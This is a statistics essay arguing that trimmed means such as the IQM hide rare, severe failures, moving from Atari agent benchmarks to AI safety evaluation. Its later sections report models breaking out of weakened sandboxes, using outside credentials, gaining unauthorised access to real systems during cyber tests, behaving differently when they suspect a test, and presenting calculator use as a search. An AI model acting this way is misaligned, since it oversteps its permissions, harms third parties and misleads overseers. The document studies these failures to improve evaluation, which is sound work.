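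### MuZero's six failed games

The *Agent57* paper shows how badly an agent can fail on some games without affecting its IQM. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 with MuZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. The percentages below are human-normalised scores, where 100% is the human level. The IQMs are calculated from the published game averages after dropping the 14 highest and 14 lowest.

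| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| IQM of game averages | 2,971% | 2,139% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| 20th percentile | 171% | 325% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 117% |
| Games above human level | 51 | 57 |

MuZero leads by a wide margin on the first three measures. But it scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, 0.03% on Venture, 3% on Pitfall! and 22% on Private Eye. It did worse than random play on Solaris, at −11%, and on Skiing, at −101%, which is about as far below random play as the human was above it. Most of these games require long exploration before any reward appears, or give a reward long after the action that earned it.

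All six games are among the 14 that the IQM drops from the bottom. The IQM would still be 2,971% if MuZero had reached human level on all six, or if it had played no better than random on the other eight. An agent could therefore fail on a quarter of the benchmark and keep the same headline score.

This also affects what developers have a reason to work on. Agent57 passed human level on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on the last one, Skiing. Its final scores on Skiing, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are all in the bottom quarter of its scores. Learning to play these four games, a large part of the project's purpose, therefore added nothing to its IQM.

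The mean isn't much better at revealing such failures. It includes all six games, but raising their scores to human level would increase MuZero's mean only from 5,662% to 5,674%, because very high scores on James Bond and a few similar games dominate the mean.

Agent57's record of 57 out of 57 is less secure than it looks. Its developers averaged six runs and reported the average's highest point during training, which favours the agent. On Skiing, it beat the human by 134 points, while the reported spread between runs was 608. Peak reporting and variation between runs can easily change a count of games above a threshold by one or two, but MuZero's failures are far too large for them to explain the contrast between the two agents.

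### Capping scores instead of trimming them

Nothing about an extreme score on James Bond requires an evaluator to drop Skiing. The outliers in human-normalised scores are nearly all at the top, but a symmetric trim removes just as many games from the bottom. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues instead capped each score:

capped score = max(0, min(score, 1))

The headline score is a capped mean over all games, in which scores above human level count as 1 and scores below random play count as 0. This resembles winsorising, except that the limits are fixed in advance. If the optimality gap uses a target of 1 and also counts negative scores as 0, it equals 1 minus the capped mean.

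MuZero's capped mean was 89.9%, compared with 100% for Agent57. Reaching human level on the six games it failed would raise MuZero's capped mean by 10.1 points but leave its interquartile mean (IQM) unchanged. The capped mean gives each game the same weight, and an agent can't make up for a failure by scoring 500 times the human level on another game.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reported similar contrasts for MEME, a more efficient successor to Agent57. They wrote that the mean and median might not suit the assessment of generality because both tend to ignore the tails. After 200 million frames, the results were:

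| | MEME | Muesli | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,305% | 2,523% | 2,856% |
| Median | 848% | 1,077% | 1,006% |
| Capped mean | 98% | 92% | 89% |
| 5th percentile | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| Games above human level | 54 | 52 | 49 |

MEME has the lowest median and the highest capped mean. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its developers tuned its settings on eight games, including four of the six that MuZero had failed. Still, an agent that reaches human level on 54 games is more general than one that does so on 49, so the median ranks them in the wrong order for anyone interested in generality.

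Capping hides any progress an agent makes beyond the cap. With more training, MEME and Agent57 both reached a capped mean of 100%, although MEME's median was then 1,185% and Agent57's was 1,933%. The cap also depends on the human reference score, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge may underestimate what people can do. If it does, an agent gets the maximum score for fairly weak play. A higher cap would reduce both problems, but it would again let high scores on some games offset low scores on others.

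### Does the IQM remove bad runs or whole games?

Pooling runs could in principle protect the IQM from odd runs on any game. In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026) object that trimming the pooled runs removes whole games in practice. They examined agents that learn a model of the game, like MuZero, on Atari 100k, with five runs per game. Nearly all runs on Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fell in the top quarter, and nearly all runs on Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fell in the bottom quarter. Scores differed much more between games than between runs of the same game, so sorting the runs mostly grouped them by game. With 26 games, each dropped quarter contains six and a half games' worth of runs.

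Lim and colleagues argue that this encourages researchers to neglect the games in the bottom quarter. They also show that a high overall score can conceal poor results on harder games. They split the 26 games into two groups of 13, based on whether four earlier agents averaged above or below 75% of the human score. DIAMOND, a recent agent, scored 21 times as high on the easier group as on the harder one. Its overall mean of 1.46 was the best of the agents they compared, but its results on the harder group were the worst.

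Part of the gap between the groups exists because agents' scores were used to divide them. But DIAMOND was not one of the four agents whose scores were used, so its 21-fold gap is more informative than their gap of about 11-fold.

As an alternative, Lim and colleagues propose Sym-HNS, the harmonic mean of the two group means a and b:

Sym-HNS = 2ab / (a + b)

Under the harmonic mean, an agent with group means of 1 and 10 scores 1.82, while an agent with 5.5 in both groups scores 5.5, although both have an arithmetic mean of 5.5. A harmonic mean over all 26 games would not work, because a single score of 0 makes the result 0 and negative scores make it meaningless. Averaging within each group first avoids both problems as long as both group means are positive.

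By this measure, the best agent is their own, JEDI, which has a lower overall mean than DIAMOND (1.36). Their case against the IQM is convincing, but Sym-HNS also has serious problems. When the two group means are far apart, the score depends almost entirely on the lower one. A small absolute gain in the weaker group counts (b/a)² times as much as the same gain in the stronger group. With DIAMOND's 21-fold gap, it counts 441 times as much, a weighting few people would choose deliberately.

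It can also hide failures within a group, since each group mean is an ordinary average. The four earlier agents together averaged 0.19 on the harder group, and 0.59 on its best game, Bank Heist. On the two worst games, Private Eye and Seaquest, they averaged 0.03 and 0.01. If both scores fell to 0, Sym-HNS would drop by less than 2%.

JEDI had the best mean on the harder group but only the second-best IQM, so a few games probably account for much of its lead. For example, it was the first of these agents to exceed human level on Bank Heist. The two group means are more useful than their harmonic mean because they show how large the gap between the groups is.

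### Averaging runs before trimming

Because the IQM pools all the runs, it can also drop the failed runs of an unreliable algorithm. If a run on one game fails and its score falls from the middle half of the pooled scores to the bottom quarter, the IQM excludes that score and includes the highest score previously trimmed from the bottom. This lowers the IQM slightly, by the same amount whether the failed run scores just below the cutoff or zero. If all of a game's runs are already in the bottom quarter, a failure on that game has no effect on the IQM.

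Both cases probably occur in the results of Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*. They developed a method that makes an agent explore by choosing goals that are both new and reachable. The main version multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score, and the additive version adds them. They measured coverage, the share of possible goals the agent had visited, averaged over training. Their headline score is the IQM of 20 runs in each of 13 environments.

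The additive version collapsed on some runs in the two hardest mazes. In AntMaze-H, one of these mazes, its coverage averaged 0.09, compared with 0.32 for the main version and 0.05 for random actions. It still ranked second by IQM, but fifth by median. The first column below is the published IQM, and the others are calculated from the published averages for each environment.

| Method | IQM of all runs | IQM of environment averages | Median of environment averages | Mean |
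|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.802 |
| Additive version | 0.841 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| New goal considered at every step | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.826 | 0.776 |
| One goal per episode | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.746 |
| AdaGoal (an earlier method) | 0.787 | 0.772 | 0.858 | 0.714 |

If an evaluator averages the runs in each environment before trimming, the additive version loses its lead over the version that considers a new goal at every step. It ranks third by the mean. Its second place was already uncertain because the confidence intervals of the second and third methods overlap.

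Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the IQM trims the collapsed runs, because they want the score to show typical performance. That is reasonable if a user can train the agent several times and keep the best run. For someone who can train it only once, the chance of a collapse is an important part of the result.

They explain the additive version's low median by saying that the median, unlike the IQM, takes the collapsed runs into account. This is only partly right, because failed runs affect a median of environment averages only if they push an environment from above the middle to below it. On the other maze, PointMaze-H, the additive version averaged 0.77 and the main version 0.94. Matching the main version there would raise the additive version's median from 0.825 to 0.869, almost level with the main version's. Matching it on AntMaze-H would leave the median unchanged.

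Averaging first therefore only partly helps. A failed run lowers its environment's average, and it affects the trimmed mean as long as that environment stays in the middle half. But the trim still removes the hardest environments, including AntMaze-H for all five methods in the table. Averaging first also makes the score somewhat less robust, because one extremely high run can raise the average for a whole game.

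Coverage can't exceed 1, so these data don't have the outliers that first led researchers to trim Atari scores. An ordinary mean would have included every environment without letting any one dominate.

### The gain in precision and the lost games

The IQM solves a problem that arises when scores have no ceiling. On James Bond, Agent57's reported spread between runs was 9,132 points, or 33 times the difference between human and random play. On Skiing, the spread was 0.05 times that game's human-random difference. An ordinary mean over the 57 games combines these as if they were on the same scale, so luck on James Bond can outweigh an improvement on Skiing.

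Agarwal and colleagues showed the IQM's gain in precision mainly by comparing it with the median, which is unusually noisy. A capped mean also removes the noise from James Bond, because every run that beats the human counts as 1, and it still includes the failures on Skiing. Rescaling between the lowest and highest possible scores does the same wherever those scores are known. Both methods keep every game in the headline score, although capping discards how far an agent exceeds human level.

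The IQM is therefore most useful for comparing training algorithms on a typical game, when no particular game matters and there is no agreed cap. For example, a researcher choosing between MuZero and Agent57 for further development might reasonably prefer MuZero because it scores much higher on the middle half of the games. The IQM can't support a claim that an agent can learn every game in the collection, because that claim depends on the games the IQM drops.

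A performance profile can show both kinds of information, but only if readers can see its lower end. Lim and colleagues point out that the wide range of human-normalised scores draws attention to the high scores and squeezes the low ones into a narrow strip. A separate plot of scores from 0 to 1 would avoid this. At a threshold of 1, a curve drawn from game averages would be at 89% for MuZero and 100% for Agent57.

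## Why trimming removes rare failures

MuZero's failures on six Atari games harmed nobody and had no effect on its IQM. If an AI agent broke into someone else's computer system equally rarely, those failures would have no effect on its IQM either.

### What a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers now publish similar documents. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the Claude models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They considered the risk that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions, might act on its own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but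 not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The table paraphrases five of them and gives an example of a result that would weaken each.

| Claim | Example of a result that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A few successes on tests of acting unnoticed |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A familiar kind of failure that is rare but very costly |
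| Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Signs of the same hidden aim in unrelated tests |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | A cluster of severe failures in one kind of scenario |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from these kinds of misalignment | One severe action that the monitoring missed |

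Most of these results would be only a small part of the data, at one end of the distribution. Two of the claims are also explicitly about expected harm, which is the mean harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The distribution of harm is extremely skewed, since most runs do no harm and a few could do a lot. A trimmed mean would therefore be heavily biased towards zero harm.

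### The argument in steps

The case against using a trimmed mean as safety evidence has four steps:

1. A safety case makes claims about severe and rare outcomes.
2. If the severe failures make up no more than the trim fraction, a trimmed mean drops them all, and their severity has no effect on the result. An agent that reads one file without permission can get the same score as an agent that deletes a hospital's records.
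3. Two systems can therefore have the same trimmed mean even if one never fails badly and the other fails badly in up to a share α of its runs.
4. If a score would be the same whether or not a claim is true, it is not evidence for the claim.

Bayes' rule makes the last step precise:

odds of safety after seeing the score = odds before × P(score if safe) / P(score if unsafe)

If safe and unsafe systems differ only in the part of the distribution that the trim removes, both are equally likely to produce a given trimmed score, so the score doesn't change the odds that a system is safe.

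However, a trimmed mean can still be evidence against a safety claim. If each scenario scores 1 when the system fails and 0 when it doesn't, an IQM above 0% shows that the system failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios. An IQM of 0% is compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 25%.

The middle scores might also be indirect evidence about the extremes if systems that behave better in ordinary cases have fewer severe failures. This is plausible, but an evaluator could confirm it only by measuring the severe failures, and would have to do so again for each new generation of models.

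### Failures in weakened sandboxes

AI agents that run commands and edit files often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests what its models do when the sandbox is deliberately weak. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. The formula for right-or-wrong items gives these trimmed versions:

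| Model | Failure rate | 1% trim | 10% trim | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 38.8% | 36.3% | 28% | 0% |

The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% is a large improvement, but someone who saw only the IQM would conclude that Anthropic had eliminated the problem in the two newer models. The median doesn't even distinguish those models from Mythos 5. Even a 1% trim removes almost a third of the newer models' failures.

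*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that looks separately at whether an agent leaves the sandbox and what it does afterwards. Siren gives the agent a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. After reaching outside, recent Claude models misbehaved much less often than earlier models. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 21–32% for reaching outside and 0.6–1.6% for misusing what they found, using 26 weakened environments. The IQM would be 0–14% for reaching outside and 0% for misuse.

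A developer who relied on the IQM could also miss the benefit of its own safety work. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of 21% to 0.8%, but the IQM would be 0% both before and after.

These rates don't predict how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the scenarios are deliberately tempting. The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. An untrimmed rate has the same problems, but it at least shows that the failures occur.

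In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. An IQM would drop 10.75 runs from each end of the score range, including all nine of these.

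### Rare successes on dangerous tasks

When an evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, the important results are the highest scores. A model that can carry out one kind of serious cyberattack is dangerous even if it fails at twenty others.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. A 25% trim would drop the top nine and a half task scores, so if each task is scored as solved or unsolved, a model could solve nine of the 38 and still have an IQM of 0%. METR concluded that the tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

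Sometimes a single task provides much of the evidence that one model is better than another. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this judgment mainly on strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. If an evaluator combined that task with several others on which the two models did about equally well, a trimmed mean of the improvements would probably drop the Speedrun result.

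Anthropic's biology tests show why the best result can matter more than the typical one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a passage from the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks) describing an exercise in which teams wrote reports with the model's help. An expert team wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That highest score is a better indicator of the danger than an average would be, because one workable plan could be enough to cause harm. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should make clear what higher score would have triggered its next safety threshold, because without that number outsiders can't tell how close the best report came.

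Trimming can also hide progress when a model succeeds on most tasks. Pogorelec reports that in a test with 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The difference is about 150 vulnerabilities, but both models have an IQM of 100%. Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Those bugs matter most for judging what the new model adds for both attackers and defenders.

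### When failures occur on different items each time

An agent that fails in different scenarios in each evaluation causes the same problem as the rotating price increases in Waller's example. If it fails in 3% of scenarios each time, every IQM is 0%, and so is the average of a hundred of them.

An evaluator can try to avoid this by averaging each scenario's runs before trimming across scenarios. This works only if the failures are spread out and there are many runs. The table gives the IQM of the scenario averages for a large benchmark on which the agent fails in 3% of all runs.

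| Runs per scenario | Failures equally likely in every scenario | Failures always in the same 3% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 0% |

With ten runs per scenario, about 26% of the scenarios have at least one failure, barely more than the quarter that the trim removes. With a hundred runs, most scenarios have two or more failures, and the IQM is close to the true rate. But if the failures always occur in the same few scenarios, the IQM stays at 0% however many runs the evaluator adds.

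Real incidents can cluster in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. More runs of unrelated evaluations would not have revealed this problem and would only have made the incidents a smaller share of the total.

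### Objections

Some apparent failures are grading errors. A monitoring program might flag an agent for opening a file it had permission to read. The remedy, as with faulty answer keys, is to inspect the flagged runs, correct the mistakes and record each correction. If an agent fails 31 of 1,000 scenarios, a reviewer can read all 31 transcripts.

Reviewers should also check some of the runs that passed, because a search for failures can easily miss some. Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission only while assembling material to share with METR.

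A second objection, also true, is that estimates of rare events are noisy. If the 43 AISI runs were independent, 9 failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. The difference between 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 is far too small to rank the two models. An evaluator would need around 120,000 independent scenarios per model to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

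Trimming doesn't show how often failures occur, even when it produces a narrow interval around an IQM of 0%. It is more useful to report the number of failures, the number of runs and an interval for the failure rate, and to collect more runs of the scenarios where failures seem most likely. Even after 300 independent runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

Defenders of trimming can also point out that an ordinary average can look reassuring just because the evaluator included a lot of harmless data, which dilutes rare failures. After its first scan, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The apparent rate fell from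 one in 47,000 transcripts to one in 120 million, although the number of known incidents rose from three to four.

Each additional failure still raises the average while the IQM stays at 0%. An evaluator can also weight failures by severity, which turns the average into an estimate of expected harm. Suppose reading a private file counts as 1 unit of harm and deleting a company's backups counts as 1,000. In 1,000 runs, agent A reads private files 30 times. Agent B does so twice, but it also deletes the backups once.

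| | Failure rate | IQM of harm | Average harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3.0% | 0 | 0.03 |
| Agent B | 0.3% | 0 | 1.00 |

B looks ten times safer by failure rate, but its average harm is more than 30 times as high. The harm figure depends on a single run, and the true rate of deletions could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40,000 to one in 180. The figure also depends on the judgement that deleting the backups is 1,000 times as bad as reading a file. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts for each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

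For the rarest failures, a description of each one is more useful than any average. Anthropic reported unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 in every million. It separately disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but its description gives readers some basis for disagreeing.

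The best defence of trimming is that a capability score doesn't have to include the safety evidence. An evaluator can use the IQM to compare how well two systems do on typical tasks and publish their severe failures separately. This is reasonable as long as both are public and nobody cites the capability score as evidence of safety. The second condition is hard to meet because developers often argue that a model is safe partly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument makes the highest capability results safety evidence too, and a trimmed score leaves them out.

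### What METR looked for

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

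They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. This is the same problem as step 4 of the argument above. If a dangerous model would have produced similar results, those results are weak evidence that the model is safe.

Individual examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Publishing an untrimmed average would not have shown this, because the reviewers needed to see what the monitoring had missed. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions.

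An earlier METR review shows how much a few answers can matter in a small sample. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. If the missing answer would have been positive, counting it as negative has the same effect as trimming the most worrying response.

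METR agreed with the conclusion in that case, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. For its next review of the topic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

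Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game the test. A developer could make a claim easier to check by stating in advance which failures count as severe, how many would overturn the claim, and how many runs it will perform. An outside reviewer could then compare these criteria with the full list of results, including those a trimmed mean would drop.

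## Measures that report the tail

A full list of failures is the best evidence of a system's worst behaviour, but readers comparing systems also need numbers. Several statistics summarise the scores that a trimmed mean drops, and they can give very different values for the same results.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once in each of 1,000 scenarios and scores the harm it does. The agent does no harm in 970 scenarios. In 25 it does harm scored at 1, such as sending a message to the wrong colleague, and in 5 it does harm scored at 100, such as wiping a customer database.

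| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median harm | 0 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 0 |
| Mean harm | 0.525 |
| Share of scenarios with any harm | 3% |
| Share with a harm of 100 or more | 0.5% |
| 95th percentile of harm | 0 |
| 99th percentile of harm | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 10.5 |
| Average of the worst five | 100 |
| Greatest harm | 100 |

### Definitions and weak points

The simplest tail measure is the share of scenarios in which harm reaches a chosen threshold. It requires only a decision about which failures count, rather than a full severity scale. The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results, since a threshold of 101 would reduce this agent's rate to zero. The rate also doesn't reflect how far harm exceeds the threshold, so it would still be 0.5% if each of the five severe failures had done a million units of harm.

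A quantile is the value that a given share of the results do not exceed. The tail is at the low quantiles when high scores are good, as with the 5th percentile that exposed MuZero's failures on Atari, and at the high quantiles when the score measures harm. A quantile marks a point in the tail but does not reflect how extreme the results beyond it are. The 99th percentile here would stay at 1 if the number of severe failures doubled to ten, but an eleventh would raise it to 100.

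Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst share q of results. With the harms sorted from worst to best as h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ hₙ, it is

CVaR = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_qn) / qn

The worst 5% of results average (5 × 100 + 25 × 1 + 20 × 0) / 50 = 10.5. A 5% trim removes these same 50 results from the harmful end. The other 95% average 0, so the overall mean is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 0.525.

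CVaR depends heavily on q. It is 100 for the worst 0.5%, 50.5 for the worst 1% and 5.25 for the worst 10%. It also adds no information beyond the failure rate when each scenario is scored only as a pass or a fail. At q = 5%, a failure rate of 3% gives a CVaR of 60%, and every failure rate of 5% or more gives 100%.

The average of the worst k results uses a fixed number of results instead of a fixed share, so it is easy to publish the k cases next to it. But it changes with the size of the test. With the same mix of outcomes, a test of only 200 scenarios would have had one severe failure and five minor ones. The average of the worst five would have been 20.8 instead of 100, while CVaR at 5% would still have been 10.5.

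The minimum score, or here the greatest harm, is the case k = 1. If severe failures occur at a rate of 0.5%, a test with 100 independent scenarios has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a test with 1,000 has a 99% chance. An evaluator who runs more scenarios will therefore tend to report a worse minimum for the same system.

Severity-weighted expected harm, the average harm per run, is 0.525 here, and the five severe failures account for 95% of it. An agent that caused 1 unit of harm in each of 525 of the 1,000 scenarios would get the same score without any severe failures.

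### What a clean test can rule out

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit this rule to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate. After a thousand trials without a severe failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 severe failures in a million uses.

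The bound accounts only for random sampling error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a monitor catches only half of severe failures, 1,000 trials with no recorded severe failures are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

When failures have occurred, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For five severe failures in 1,000 trials, it is about 1.05%, or about 10,500 severe failures in a million uses, compared with 5,000 at the observed rate. CVaR is just as uncertain, with a value of 10.5 and a standard error of about 4.5.

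Measuring very low failure rates requires very large tests. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth of that rate, takes about ten million trials.

Importance sampling reduces the number of model runs needed for a precise estimate by testing failure-prone inputs more often and then correcting for the oversampling. If an input is 50 times as common in the test as in the population of interest, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method works well when failures cluster. In one family of school maths problems, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. For one model and problem family, ordinary sampling needed 156 times as many model runs to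 reach the same precision.

Kim and colleagues also found that models with more than 99.9% accuracy can differ in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4 (0.025% against 0.061%). But the rates they estimated were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, and they left out cases with too few observed failures. Their experiments therefore do not show that the method works for failure rates of one in 100,000.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often responses exceed a high threshold by approaching it in stages. They find the level that a set share of responses exceed, generate more prompts whose responses exceed it, and repeat. If a tenth of the responses pass each of three stages, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.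 But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

### From test scenarios to real use

Evaluators often choose scenarios that are difficult or tempting, so a test can overestimate how often severe failures occur in real use. Suppose the 1,000 scenarios represent a kind of situation that makes up one in 10,000 real uses, and the agent never fails severely in the others. The rate of 0.5% then becomes 0.5% × 1/10,000, or one in two million. A million uses would produce half a severe failure on average, not the 5,000 expected at the test rate. The test can also underestimate the rate if it leaves out a kind of failure that real users meet.

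*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how an OpenAI model's misbehaviour would change after release. The researchers took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last response with one from an unreleased model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic. For misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave were correct in only 54%.

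The simulated rates were less reliable than this comparison suggests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but one prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. That prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation put the rate at 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

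A representative sample of conversations contains few rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators therefore still need adversarial tests to find possible failures, although those tests can't measure how often the failures will occur.

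### Success on every attempt

An agent that succeeds most of the time may still be too unreliable for daily use. The measure pass^k is the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. After n trials with c successes, the usual estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure, so pass^8 is 2.2%. The more lenient pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, is 100%.

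*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is correct on average but very noisy when n is close to k, since nine successes would have given 20% and ten 100%. It becomes useful when evaluators average it over many tasks or run many more than k trials.

The 1,000-scenario test can't provide this measure because the agent ran each scenario only once. Repeated runs would show whether the failures are spread evenly over all the scenarios or always occur in the same 30. With a hundred runs of each scenario, pass^100 would average about 5% in the first case and 97% in the second. Pass^k also gives a misdirected message and a wiped database the same weight, unless the evaluator counts only severe failures.

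A few clean runs can also make a risky prompt look safe, as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request but less safe after 1,000.

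The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. It is also very sensitive to errors by the AI judge that classified the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The estimated probability of harm for each request is more informative. Angell and colleagues show how to estimate it with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the answers.

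### The worst tasks in RT-LRM

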